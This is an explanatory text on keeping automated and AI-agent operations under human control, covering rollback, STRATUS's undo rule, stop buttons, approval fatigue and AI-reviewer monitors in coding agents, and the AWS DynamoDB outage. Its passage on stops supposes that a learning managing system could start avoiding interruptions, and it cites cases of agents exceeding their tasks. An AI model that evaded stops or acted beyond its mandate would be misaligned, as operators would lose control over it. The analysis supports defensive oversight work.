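A database can treat a group of operations as a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. Making the whole move one transaction would make interruptions easy to handle, but creating a copy may take several minutes, and a transaction that long could hold up every customer trying to order.

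Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed a way around this problem. A saga is a long transaction that designers have written as a sequence of shorter ones, between which other work can proceed. The system guarantees that either all the short transactions succeed or compensating transactions amend the part that has already run. If T stands for a step and C for its compensation, interrupting the shop's plan after the second step gives

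T1, T2, C2, C1

The executor creates the new copy, blocks orders, lifts the block and deletes the new copy. The reverse order matters more once the traffic has moved. New orders then reach the new copy first, so deleting it before returning them to the old one could lose them. The full list might look like this:

| Completed step | Compensation | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| New copy created | Delete it | The machine time spent |
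| Orders blocked | Lift the block | Customers who gave up |
| Traffic redirected | Block orders again, transfer the recent ones to the old copy, and send the traffic back | Sales lost during the second interruption |
| Old copy deleted | Create another from a surviving copy | Anything that existed only on the old one |

Going back becomes harder with each step. Two minutes after the redirection, the executor has to transfer about 60 orders before it can return to the old copy, and after an hour it has to transfer about 1,800. It therefore makes sense to wait before deleting the old copy, while the executor can still return to it.

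Customers and other programs can see the effects of a short transaction before the saga has finished. If the new copy shows a wrong price for two minutes, somebody may buy at that price, and compensating for the redirection doesn't cancel the sale.

A compensation can also fail. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a design in which the managing system tests every plan in an isolated virtual machine before putting it forward. The tests include automatically generated cases meant to find compensations with side effects. They could show, for instance, that lifting the block fails if the old copy has restarted in the meantime, but they can't show how a bank will respond to 60 refunds.

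### What rollback can't bring back

Rollback can restore a configuration exactly, whereas compensation only offsets the effects of a change. For example, before the managing system switches traffic from an old copy to a new one, it records the current setting so that it can restore it later.

Data is harder to roll back because customers keep changing it. Suppose the managing system records the whole database at 19:05 and the engineer rolls back at 19:12. Restoring the recorded database would erase the 210 orders placed in those seven minutes. She would want to restore the shop's earlier arrangement of machines but keep the new orders.

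Rollback also depends on what the record contains. A log entry showing that a database copy existed on machine 7 doesn't help anyone recover its contents. Instead of deleting the old copy, the shop could disconnect it and keep it for a week, which would take some extra storage. Deleting it after that week is still irreversible, but by then someone will probably have noticed any fault in the new copy.

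Rollback can't recall messages that the system has already sent. If a shop's faulty plan emails 500 customers that their orders have failed, restoring the database leaves those customers confused, and some may have ordered again. The shop can only send a second email to correct the first. It could hold outgoing messages until the plan has passed its final test, but this would also delay correct messages.

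By the time the engineer intervenes, the card company may have charged a customer and the warehouse may have sent the parcel. The shop can request a refund or a return, but the other company keeps its own records and has to cooperate. A plan that affects outside companies therefore needs more checking before it runs than one whose effects stay on the shop's own machines.

### Repair attempts that must not make things worse

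Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built their system around undoing failed repairs. STRATUS is a group of language-model agents that detect, diagnose and repair failures in cloud services without human intervention. Its rule, transactional no-regression, requires that a repair attempt leave the system no worse than before. Severity measures how bad the system's condition is:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × violated service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

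The w's are positive weights, and a total outage has infinite severity. An attempt proceeds as follows:

1. The repair agent records the current state.
2. It runs a sequence of at most 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity again.
4. If the severity is the same or lower, the changes stay. Otherwise another agent undoes the whole attempt.

In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. A defective program version raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS returns the system to a severity of 15.

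The undo agent in STRATUS works from a stack, a list it reads from the latest entry back. Each entry records a change and the earlier state of the changed resource. The agent restores these states one by one and leaves the rest of the system alone. It can do this because platforms such as Kubernetes accept a description of the desired state and bring it about themselves. STRATUS refuses any command it cannot undo, or replaces it with a reversible one. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

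Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on the 13 repair problems of AIOpsLab, a test suite of failures in emulated cloud systems:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 9 of 13 | 812 s |
| Only one attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 s |
| Several attempts, without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s |
| Best rival agent | 6 of 13 | 223 s |

Retrying helped STRATUS little unless it first undid the failed attempt. It solved nine of the thirteen problems with the undo and three without it, a large difference, though the sample is small. Chen and colleagues explain that each failed repair makes the system harder to fix. More than 80 percent of the problems took at least one retry, and over 30 percent took five or more. A newer model might get more repairs right the first time and benefit less from the undo.

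On a second test suite, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, while the rival agent succeeded 9.2 percent of the time. This result is less convincing because in eight problems STRATUS succeeded by restarting the failing programs, which cleared the artificial fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not work on real faults that persist, such as a wrong configuration.

The proof of the guarantee is that if no attempt ends with a higher severity than it began with, the severity between attempts can never exceed its initial value. This assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time, that the undo restores the recorded state exactly, and that the severity stays constant while the agents only read data. In a real shop, a rise in traffic during an attempt could increase the alerts and cause STRATUS to undo a good repair.

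The rule also does not limit what customers experience during an attempt, and the severity can rise to 30 before the undo begins. It covers only what the formula counts. If the shop has spare database copies, deleting one may trigger no alert, so the severity stays the same and the change passes. STRATUS relies on its ban on irreversible commands to prevent such losses, but Chen and colleagues concede that the ban may miss some destructive commands. They also say that it remains difficult to perfectly undo changes to an application's internal state or interactions with outsiders.

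STRATUS's lock allows only one agent at a time to make changes, but it doesn't stop an engineer from making changes by hand. If she repairs a setting during an attempt that later fails, undoing the attempt may overwrite her repair with the old value. To prevent this, she would need to take the same lock or stop STRATUS first.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, recommends enforcing safety properties that make agents' actions reversible, and cites only STRATUS in support. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from the team that built STRATUS, using emulated systems.

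### Whose command takes precedence?

When the engineer orders 12 servers and the managing system wants 8, something has to settle which command counts. Behringer, Pritikin and colleagues (2015), in *Autonomic Networking*, rank the sources of commands in networks that manage themselves. The document gives the consensus of a research group of the Internet Research Task Force and is not a formal standard. From lowest to highest priority, the ranking is:

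- the default behavior of the self-managing functions
- "intent", a general policy for the whole network, such as saving energy
- settings for a particular device, which may come from a command line or from a management program

Routing already works this way. If an administrator enters a fixed route, it takes priority over the one that the routing algorithm computes.

The conclusion by Behringer and colleagues that administrators can always overrule the automatic behavior is only partly true. The highest level of commands also includes those from management software, and they leave open how to rank commands within that level. If a controller program keeps rewriting a device's settings, an administrator's command may hold only until the next rewrite. A right to intervene needs a rule that distinguishes people from programs, as well as one channel from another.

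In some critical systems, the software prevails over the person. Behringer and colleagues mention nuclear power plants, whose designers sometimes expect a well-defined algorithm to be more reliable than a human operator, especially in rare situations. For networks, they let the person prevail but want the software to warn her if her setting may conflict with the automatic behavior. The shop's software could give a similar warning when someone sets a fixed number of servers just before a sale.

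A reasonable priority order for the shop would rank a stop command above any command to proceed, and the engineer's other commands above the planner's. If two engineers disagree about the database move, the plan should then halt at a safe configuration while they talk. Hard constraints would also apply to the engineer unless she used the separate emergency channel, because without them a typing mistake could delete the payment records.

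Software can also hand over control without being asked. An aircraft's autopilot, for example, switches itself off outside a set range of flight conditions. Behringer and colleagues report the objection that this may be the worst possible time to hand over, because the pilots don't fully understand the situation and may be under great stress. They advise against a general rule of disabling self-managing functions in unexpected conditions. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, want a language-model agent to return control to its user when it gets stuck and keeps failing.

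The two recommendations are compatible if the software hands over only the task it is stuck on. A planner that has failed five times to move a database should leave the database to the engineer, but the shop can keep adding servers automatically while she works on it. Otherwise she has to manage the traffic by hand as well.

### Tools that erase manual changes

A deployment tool may undo a manual change after it takes effect. Many teams describe the software they want to run in files under version control, and the tool keeps making the live system match this declared state. It treats a manual change as an error, so if the files specify ten servers and an engineer starts five more by hand during a rush, the tool may remove the five when it next compares the system with the files. Yang and colleagues call such mismatches drift. They also warn of race conditions, in which two tools change the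 same resource at once, and propose locks that all the tools would share.

The engineer can edit the files, which makes her change last but may require a colleague's review. In an emergency she is more likely to suspend the tool. Common tools for Kubernetes differ in what their switches do:

| Tool | Switch | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | A "suspend" setting for each set of resources | A run that has already started |
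| Argo CD | Turning off automatic synchronization for an application | Synchronization that someone starts by hand |
| Argo CD | Turning off only "self-heal", the reversal of manual changes | Automatic updates when the files change |
| Kubernetes | Pausing the rollout of a new program version | The old and new copies that are already running, side by side |

If the engineer suspends Flux just after it has begun a run, that run can still remove her five servers. Kubernetes' standard rollback command does not work on a paused rollout, so an engineer who has paused one has to resume it before she can roll it back.

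A switch also affects only its own tool. Suspending Flux doesn't suspend the autoscaler, which can replace a number the engineer has set by hand. If one Argo CD application manages another's settings, the parent may turn the other's automatic synchronization back on, because the switch is part of the declared state.

Lifting the suspension also needs care, because the tool will compare the files with the live system again and remove the extra servers unless someone has added them to the files.

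### What makes a stop reliable

A stop must work without help from the system it stops. The engineer's console should run on separate machines, with a separate login service and, if possible, a separate network connection. The most dependable method is to withdraw the managing system's permission to change anything, which works even if the planner has crashed or does not respond to a stop command. A managing system that learns from experience could start avoiding interruptions, which is another reason to deny it access to the stop mechanism.

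Withdrawing permission right after the block would leave the shop closed, because the executor could no longer lift the block. The designers could have the database lift it after 60 seconds unless the executor renews it. They would also have to ensure that the new copy accepts orders only while the old one is still blocked. Otherwise both copies could accept orders at the same time and end up with different records.

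The stop should take effect within a known time. If the executor looks for a stop command only between steps, then

longest wait = time to deliver the command + time for the longest step

If a stop command takes two seconds to arrive and creating a copy takes four minutes, the engineer may wait just over four minutes for the plan to stop. Copying the data in ten-second portions, with a check after each, would cut this to 12 seconds. A limit on the number of commands, such as the 20 in STRATUS, gives less assurance because a single command can take minutes. Withdrawing permissions can also take time to work. If the managing system holds an access token that stays valid for an hour and the database doesn't check for cancellations, the system can keep using the database for up to an hour after its permissions are withdrawn.

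A stop should remain in force until a person lifts it, even if the managing system restarts. It must also prevent the loop from issuing the same plan under a new number a minute later. This means storing the stop outside the managing system and applying it to a kind of action, such as "no database moves", as well as to the plan in progress. If the stop expired automatically, the plan could resume while the engineer was still investigating. But if the engineer forgot to lift it, the shop might fail to react to next Friday's sale. The console could remind the engineer every hour and show who stopped what, and why.

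The people on call need to rehearse the stop to find out whether the shop's own button works. They can't infer this from the laws that require a stop function, or from real outages in which operators switched automation off, as Amazon Web Services did in October 2025. On a quiet morning, the team could run the database move on a test system and press the button during and after each of the four steps, for a total of eight trials. In each trial they would time the stop, check whether customers could still buy something, and confirm that no order had disappeared. They should also practice lifting the stop, and repeat the trials whenever someone changes the plan, because a new step may leave the system in a state that nobody has prepared a way to recover from.

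## Can the person on watch understand the plan and act in time?

An engineer who has rehearsed using a stop button must still realize that a plan is going wrong and press the button before the damage is permanent. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives reasons to doubt that people in this position can do so. It argues that designers automate the routine work and leave people to supervise it and take over when it fails. The cases that reach those people are therefore rare and hard. They also get less practice, because the machine does the routine work, and they know less about the system's current condition than they did when they ran it by hand.

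Suppose the shop's engineer used to move a database copy by hand every month. She knew how long each step took and what the logs looked like when a copy was falling behind. The moves are then automatic for two years, until one fails during a sale and she has to deal with it herself for the first time since the change.

Elkhatib and Elhabbash (2021), in *If a System is Learning to Self-adapt, Who's Teaching?*, apply a similar argument to self-adaptive software. They expect human intervention to become more critical as automation increases, and want people to keep checking things such as whether the system's goals are still valid. Their two-page position paper contains no data, so the evidence has to come from studies of people at work.

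### How often people miss a mistake

People tend to watch a machine less closely once it has proved reliable, and they may accept its recommendation without checking it independently, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 people with basic to advanced Python skills supervised a coding agent. Each participant had six short tasks. In two the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that the automatic checks caught, and in two it had an error that they missed. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

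Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. So asking the shop's engineer how sure she is would reveal little about whether she has missed something.

Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits Bainbridge's argument, because programming skill helped, and people may practice it less once they mostly supervise.

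A visible failure made people more careful, but possibly not for long. Participants fixed the hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when that task came straight after one with failed checks, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but an engineer who has just caught a bad plan may likewise relax after seeing a single good one.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test of approval requests. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user before running commands. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with it on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused that command 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked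 89 percent of the same commands.

Fatigue explains only part of this, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. The setting probably explains some of the rest, because the testers were not working on their own projects. An engineer would presumably look harder at a request to delete her own shop's data. The results also come from Anthropic, which published them to promote the classifier.

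Even a poor reviewer can be worth waiting for. An earlier calculation assumed that the engineer catches eight in ten wrong deletions, which made her review worth $1,600 per deletion. If she caught only 13.6 percent, her review would be worth 0.02 × 0.136 × $100,000 = $272, still far more than the cost of keeping an unneeded copy overnight. But the owners would be wrong to assume that her approval makes the data safe.

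Neither experiment compares approval in advance with a veto. If the engineer reads 60 percent of alerts in time, as in the earlier example, a veto stops 40 percent fewer bad plans than approval, assuming she recognizes them equally often. A veto could still work better if she examined a few plans closely instead of clicking through requests all day. To match the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's test, she would have to recognize about 23 percent (0.136 ÷ 0.6) of the bad plans she read about in time. An experiment comparing the two would have to measure how often people recognize bad plans under each arrangement and how many alerts they read in time.

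### What the request tells her

An agent's request for approval may also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave too little information. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits anything the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, the most common form of request in production tools is a raw command on a single line, which is also the least informative form.

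Better information may help. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Those who inspect diffs, which list the exact lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. The survey can't show that inspecting diffs caused this, because developers who are already careful may be more likely to inspect them.

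The shop's engineer could easily approve a request that reads "delete db-2" without thinking. A better request would state that the deletion is permanent and leaves two copies, and that the new copy has been serving orders without errors for 20 minutes. The engineer could then check those statements instead of piecing the facts together from logs.

### The time condition

A veto works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to take effect < time until irreversible harm

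The clock starts when the plan becomes visible to her. These invented figures for the shop assume an executor that checks for a stop command every ten seconds and a command that takes two seconds to arrive:

| | Engineer watching the console | Engineer on call, awake | Engineer on call, asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10 s | 3 min | 15 min |
| Understand | 3 min | 5 min | 8 min |
| Decide | 30 s | 2 min | 2 min |
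| Take effect | 12 s | 12 s | 12 s |
| Total | 3 min 52 s | 10 min 12 s | 25 min 12 s |

A faster stop button could save at most 12 seconds. Most of the time goes into noticing and understanding the plan, which depend on alerts and displays.

The other side of the condition differs greatly between plans:

| Plan | Irreversible harm begins after | Who can veto it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Email 500 customers that their orders have failed | A few seconds | Nobody |
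| Delete a database copy at once | A few seconds | Nobody |
| Shrink an application from 80 copies to 10 when customers need 50 | 5 minutes | Only the engineer at the console |
| Friday's plan: add servers, wait, move a database copy, delete the old one | About 9 minutes | Only the engineer at the console |
| The same plan, but keep the old copy for a week | A week | All three |

The application in the third row shrinks over about 14 minutes under the Kubernetes rate limits described earlier, but the engineer on call has only five minutes to prevent harm. By then only 45 copies remain, customers begin to give up, and their orders are lost for good. The deadline for intervening is when harm begins, which may be long before the plan ends.

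No person can veto the first two plans in time, however attentive she is. Someone has to approve them before they start, a safeguard has to forbid them, or the executor has to wait longer than the engineer's total time before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks only after it has done something irreversible has notified the person without giving her any control. A legal duty to keep a person in charge doesn't change these times.

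The shop's team should use the slower response times from past incidents. If the engineer needs ten minutes on average and the deadline is also ten minutes, she will probably be late about half the time.

Software agents often leave even less time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code's median turn, from when it starts working until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. The engineer at the console needs almost four minutes, so most turns would end before she could stop them. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns had grown to more than 45 minutes. She would have time to intervene in those, but she would have to notice a mistake somewhere in 45 minutes of work.

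### Explanations that lead to a control

Researchers on self-adaptive systems have proposed several ways to shorten the time a person needs to understand the plan and act. In *History-Aware Explanations* (2022), Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues add a layer to the MAPE-K loop that explains past decisions and lets the user influence later ones. A database stores every version of the system's measurements, its decisions and the reasons for them. The user can query this history and see the answer as text or graphs. If she disagrees with what the system is doing, she can change its priorities or, in some designs, choose an action directly.

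They demonstrated this on a simulated network that copies data between servers. The network can use a lean layout, which costs less and performs better, or a redundant one, which is more reliable. Its owners wanted a reliability score of at least 0.9 and had set priorities that favored the lean layout under normal conditions. At step 324 of 1,000, the network began to lose data packets. It kept choosing the lean layout anyway, and reliability mostly stayed below the target.

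The graphs made this visible. At step 646 the user asked to raise the priority of reliability, read a short text on how relevant that change would be, and confirmed it. Average reliability then met its target, and the scores for cost and performance fell slightly but still met theirs.

This is a good use of a person. The software worked, but the managing system's priorities no longer suited the conditions, and somebody had to notice that and change them.

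However, the trial provides little evidence about how an engineer on call would perform. The users were members of the research team who had developed the network software. The researchers also assumed a trained, attentive and calm operator, and did not measure how long users took to understand the graphs.

The design gives the operator full use of the controls only while a model of her, similar to the one by Cámara and colleagues, rates her as available, willing and capable. In the demonstration, this meant low stress and high attention. During a real outage she would probably be under stress, so the software could withhold the controls when she needed them most. It would be safer to warn her and leave the stop command available.

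### When an explanation is worth the wait

Reading an explanation takes time too. A 2020 proposal by Nianyu Li and others, which Parra-Ullauri and colleagues discuss, treats explaining as an action that the managing system may take or omit. The system should explain a plan only if the improvement in the person's decision outweighs the delay.

Suppose the shop's plan has failed after blocking new orders. The engineer must either lift the block or finish the redirection, and the shop loses 100 orders if she chooses wrong. A full explanation would raise her chance of choosing correctly from 0.7 to 0.9, which saves 0.2 × 100 = 20 orders on average. But it takes two minutes to read, and the shop would lose 60 orders in that time, at 30 a minute. With a 15-second summary, it would lose 7.5. If the summary raised her chance to even 0.8, it would save 10 orders on average, so the software should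 show the summary and keep the rest for later.

If a deletion can wait until morning, the delay does almost no harm and the full explanation is worth showing. The two probabilities are hard to estimate, because the shop could do so only by having engineers make such decisions with and without the explanation. Li's proposal computes the answer from a model of the operator, so the answer is only as reliable as the estimates that go into that model.

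A warning before the task arrives can also save time. If the managing system forecasts at 17:30 that it will probably move a database copy around 18:10, it can alert the engineer on call, who can open the console and look at the database before she has to decide anything. If she then notices the plan in ten seconds and understands it in two minutes, her total time falls from 10 minutes 12 seconds to 4 minutes 22 seconds, and she finishes well before the deletion in Friday's plan. The benefit depends on accurate forecasts. If only one warning in five is followed by a plan, she may soon stop opening the console.

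### The loop with a human teammate

*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) adds tasks involving people to every phase of the MAPE-K loop. It bases these tasks on eight factors from research on human-machine teams. For example, the person should be able to see the machine's progress and planned next steps and redirect its work, and the machine should direct her attention to critical problems.

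In the extended loop, the monitor also collects data about the person, such as her workload and response times. The analysis produces displays and ranked alerts. During planning, she can change goals or take over a task the machine can't do. During execution, the machine sends her a request for help when its confidence is low. It can also adapt to her, for instance by changing the type and frequency of alerts if her responses slow.

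Cleland-Huang and colleagues warn that a static display can become outdated within seconds, while the person is still reading it. They therefore want views that update continuously and show past actions. At the shop, a console that shows the database as it was when the alert went out could lead the engineer to try to stop a step that has already finished.

They also describe a tug-of-war, in which the person and the machine follow competing plans. On Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, flight control software acted on a wrong value for the aircraft's angle and pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to bring it up. Both planes crashed. In the shop, a milder version is an engineer adding servers that the autoscaler keeps removing. A useful display would show her that her command had taken effect and that the software had then reversed it, so she wouldn't just repeat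 the command.

The evidence for the framework is a set of worked examples from drones that support emergency responders. They show what such a loop could contain, but testing whether it helps operators notice problems sooner would require an experiment with them. Eight factors are also a lot of information for one screen, which could slow the engineer down.

### Earned trust or inattention?

Records from software agents show how supervision changes with experience. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic compared Claude Code's users by how many sessions they had completed:

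| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company describes the increase in automatic approval as a gradual build-up of trust, but notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have been changing the settings to suit themselves.

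There is some support for this view. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works, and reviewing the result. Someone who has switched off approval requests may still be doing all four. In Anthropic's internal use, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less would be a sensible response to such an improvement.

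High approval rates may also be harmless. Anthropic found that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, but most requests are probably routine. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews such requests for OpenAI's Codex. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 would have needed a person's approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of these and refused seven, and only three ended up with a person. If 99 percent of requests are harmless, even a very careful person would approve almost everything. The reviewing agent is an imperfect standard, though, since it missed about one in ten synthetic cases in which Codex went too far.

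The evidence of inattention is stronger when people approve single commands. Anthropic's testers let dangerous commands through, and 64 percent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 percent. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to scrutinize actions less before approving them, and they showed no sign of adding safeguards to compensate.

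Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more without close review. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

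In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners described clicking through familiar approval requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), two tool developers, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity, have also named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

Frequent interruptions show that people are watching, but not that they would notice a dangerous command. People interrupted Claude Code most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often used agents were no better at finding hidden errors.

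People seem to engage more with whole plans. When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for single permission requests. They may often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous. Still, the difference is another reason for the shop to show its engineer the whole plan at once.

An approval rate alone can't distinguish trust from inattention. Imagine two engineers who each receive 1,000 requests, 20 of them bad:

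| | Approved | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 97% | 16 of 20 | 14 of 980 |
| Engineer B | 97% | 1 of 20 | 29 of 980 |

A and B both approve 97 percent of requests, but A protects the shop and B hardly does. To tell them apart, someone has to know which requests were bad. As she gains experience, an engineer whose trust is justified should refuse fewer good requests and still catch most of the bad ones, while one who has stopped paying attention will refuse fewer of both.

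A convincing study would follow the same people for months, because Anthropic's comparison of new and experienced users may partly reflect who keeps using the product. It would plant a few bad requests whose effects the researchers had blocked. It would record how long each person looked at a request, whether they opened the details, and whether any interruption came before or after the harm. The researchers would have to choose clear-cut cases, since people often disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), agreement among reviewers who labeled 125 agent actions was only 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

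Nearly all these data concern developers who gave the agent a task themselves and were often at their desks while it worked. The shop's engineer did not ask for Friday's plan and may first see it on her phone. But she may also get far fewer requests and have more to lose from a mistake. Her team could test whether she notices a bad plan by occasionally including one in a rehearsal on the test system without saying which one it is. This would also give her some of the practice that automation has taken away.

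## What have failures in service shown?

Real outages are a harder test for a team than rehearsals with planted faults, because usually nobody expected the fault. Several companies have published detailed accounts of their outages. Each account can show which safeguard existed, why it failed, who stepped in, how long that took, and what the company changed afterwards. Most of this information comes from the companies that ran the systems, which know the details best but also have reputations to protect.

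### An empty address

At 11:48 PM on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer find the database service DynamoDB in Amazon Web Services' Northern Virginia region. Many of the company's other services there depend on DynamoDB. Programs find a service by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which lists its numeric addresses, and DynamoDB's entry had become empty.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the system that keeps DynamoDB's DNS records up to date. These hundreds of thousands of records direct requests to a large and changing set of load balancers, machines that spread traffic over servers. One program, the Planner, monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan that lists which of them should receive traffic and in what proportions. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans, each working independently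 in a different zone of the region.

The design had several safeguards. If one Enactor failed, the others could carry on. Each update was a transaction, so two Enactors working at once could not leave an address with a mixture of two plans. Before an Enactor started on a plan, it checked that the plan was newer than the last one applied. A clean-up removed only plans much older than the newest.

The sequence that defeated them went as follows. The plan numbers are invented, but the order of events comes from AWS:

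1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, confirms that it is newer than the plan in force, and starts applying it to one address after another.
2. A runs into unusual delays and has to retry several addresses.
3. The Planner keeps writing plans. Enactor B picks up plan 140 and quickly applies it to every address.
4. B starts the clean-up, which looks for plans much older than 140.
5. At about the same time, A reaches DynamoDB's main regional address and replaces plan 140 there with plan 100.
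6. The clean-up deletes plan 100. Because the main address now depends on that plan, its record becomes empty.

Like the approvals discussed earlier, A's check was correct when it was made, at step 1, but wrong by step 5. The transaction didn't help, because A's update was complete and consistent, only out of date. The clean-up selected plans by age and apparently did not check whether any address still used them.

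Either of two small changes would have prevented the outage. If each transaction had rechecked the plan numbers and blocked the replacement of a higher number with a lower one, plan 100 would have failed at step 5. If the clean-up had skipped any plan in use, DynamoDB would have kept outdated addresses, which would probably have done far less harm than having none.

An approval gate would not have helped. Plan 100 was good when the Planner wrote it, so an engineer who read it would have had no reason to refuse it. The error was that the Enactor applied it at the wrong time.

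The automation could not repair the damage either. The loss of the active plan left the records in an inconsistent state, which prevented every Enactor from applying any later plan. Having three Enactors protects against the loss of one machine or zone, but the inconsistent records blocked all three.

So engineers had to restore the addresses by hand. They identified the DNS records as the source by 12:38 AM, 50 minutes after the failure began. By 1:15 AM, temporary measures had reconnected some internal services and repaired internal tools needed for the rest of the recovery. Engineers restored all the records by 2:25 AM, 2 hours and 37 minutes after the failure began. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes, as their computers discarded old stored DNS answers.

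About two thirds of that time passed after the engineers had located the problem. AWS doesn't break this period down further, but the engineers evidently spent some of it repairing their own tools. A team whose repair tools depend on the failed service has to repair both the tools and the service, in the right order and under pressure.

### Repairs that caused further failures

The outage as a whole lasted until 2:20 PM, more than 14 hours, mainly because other automatic systems reacted badly to the first failure.

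EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, uses a management program that holds a temporary lease on each physical server and depends on DynamoDB to keep renewing it. Many leases expired during the outage, and when DynamoDB came back, the program tried to re-establish them all. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established recovery procedure. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 AM and restarted selected management machines, which cleared their queues. The leases were restored by 5:28 AM.

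New virtual machines could then start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. The program that checked the health of machines behind the company's network load balancers tested new machines before those settings had arrived, so a machine might fail one check and pass the next. The program kept removing working machines from service and putting them back. The extra work slowed its checks and set off automatic failover. This safeguard, which withdraws capacity in a zone that seems to have failed, withdrew capacity that was working.

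An alarm went off at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off automatic failover, all the healthy machines returned to service, and the extra connection errors stopped. At 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered, they switched automatic failover back on.

This was a good override. It disabled one function, left the load balancers running, and ended once the reason for it had passed. But it came 2 hours and 44 minutes after the alarm. AWS does not say why it took so long. The engineers had to recognize that a safeguard was doing the damage on a morning when many machines really were failing, and that must have been harder than working out how to turn it off.

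Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, had a similar problem. When the credentials on one of its machines expire, its automation replaces the machine. During the outage the replacements couldn't start, so the affected clusters were stuck halfway through the change and couldn't answer queries. At 6:45 AM engineers stopped the queue of replacements from growing, but didn't finish restoring these clusters until 4:05 AM the next day. It would have been useful to have a precondition that a new machine must be available before the automation begins to replace an old one.

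As a fallback, AWS's support site would ignore a program that supplies account information if the program gave no response. During the outage the program gave invalid responses instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. Designers of fallbacks should consider invalid responses as well as missing ones.

After the failure in Virginia, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It said it would correct the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans before enabling them again. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove during failover, and tests of the EC2 recovery, which had lacked a procedure. Disabling the automation has a drawback, since AWS calls it crucial for adding capacity and handling hardware failures. But the same timing fault could have occurred in any region that ran the same programs, so AWS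 was probably right to disable them everywhere.

### A stop that another program lifted

Before Reddit's outage in August 2016, engineers took the sensible precaution of switching off automation that might interfere with a risky change they were about to make.

The automation was an autoscaler, which added and removed servers as traffic changed. A small program on each server registered it in a shared directory called ZooKeeper, and the autoscaler treated a server missing from the directory as unhealthy. Williams, then leader of the site's infrastructure team, describes the plan in his talk *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*. The engineers would start a new directory, stop the autoscaler, move the servers' registrations across, point the autoscaler at the new directory, and restart it.

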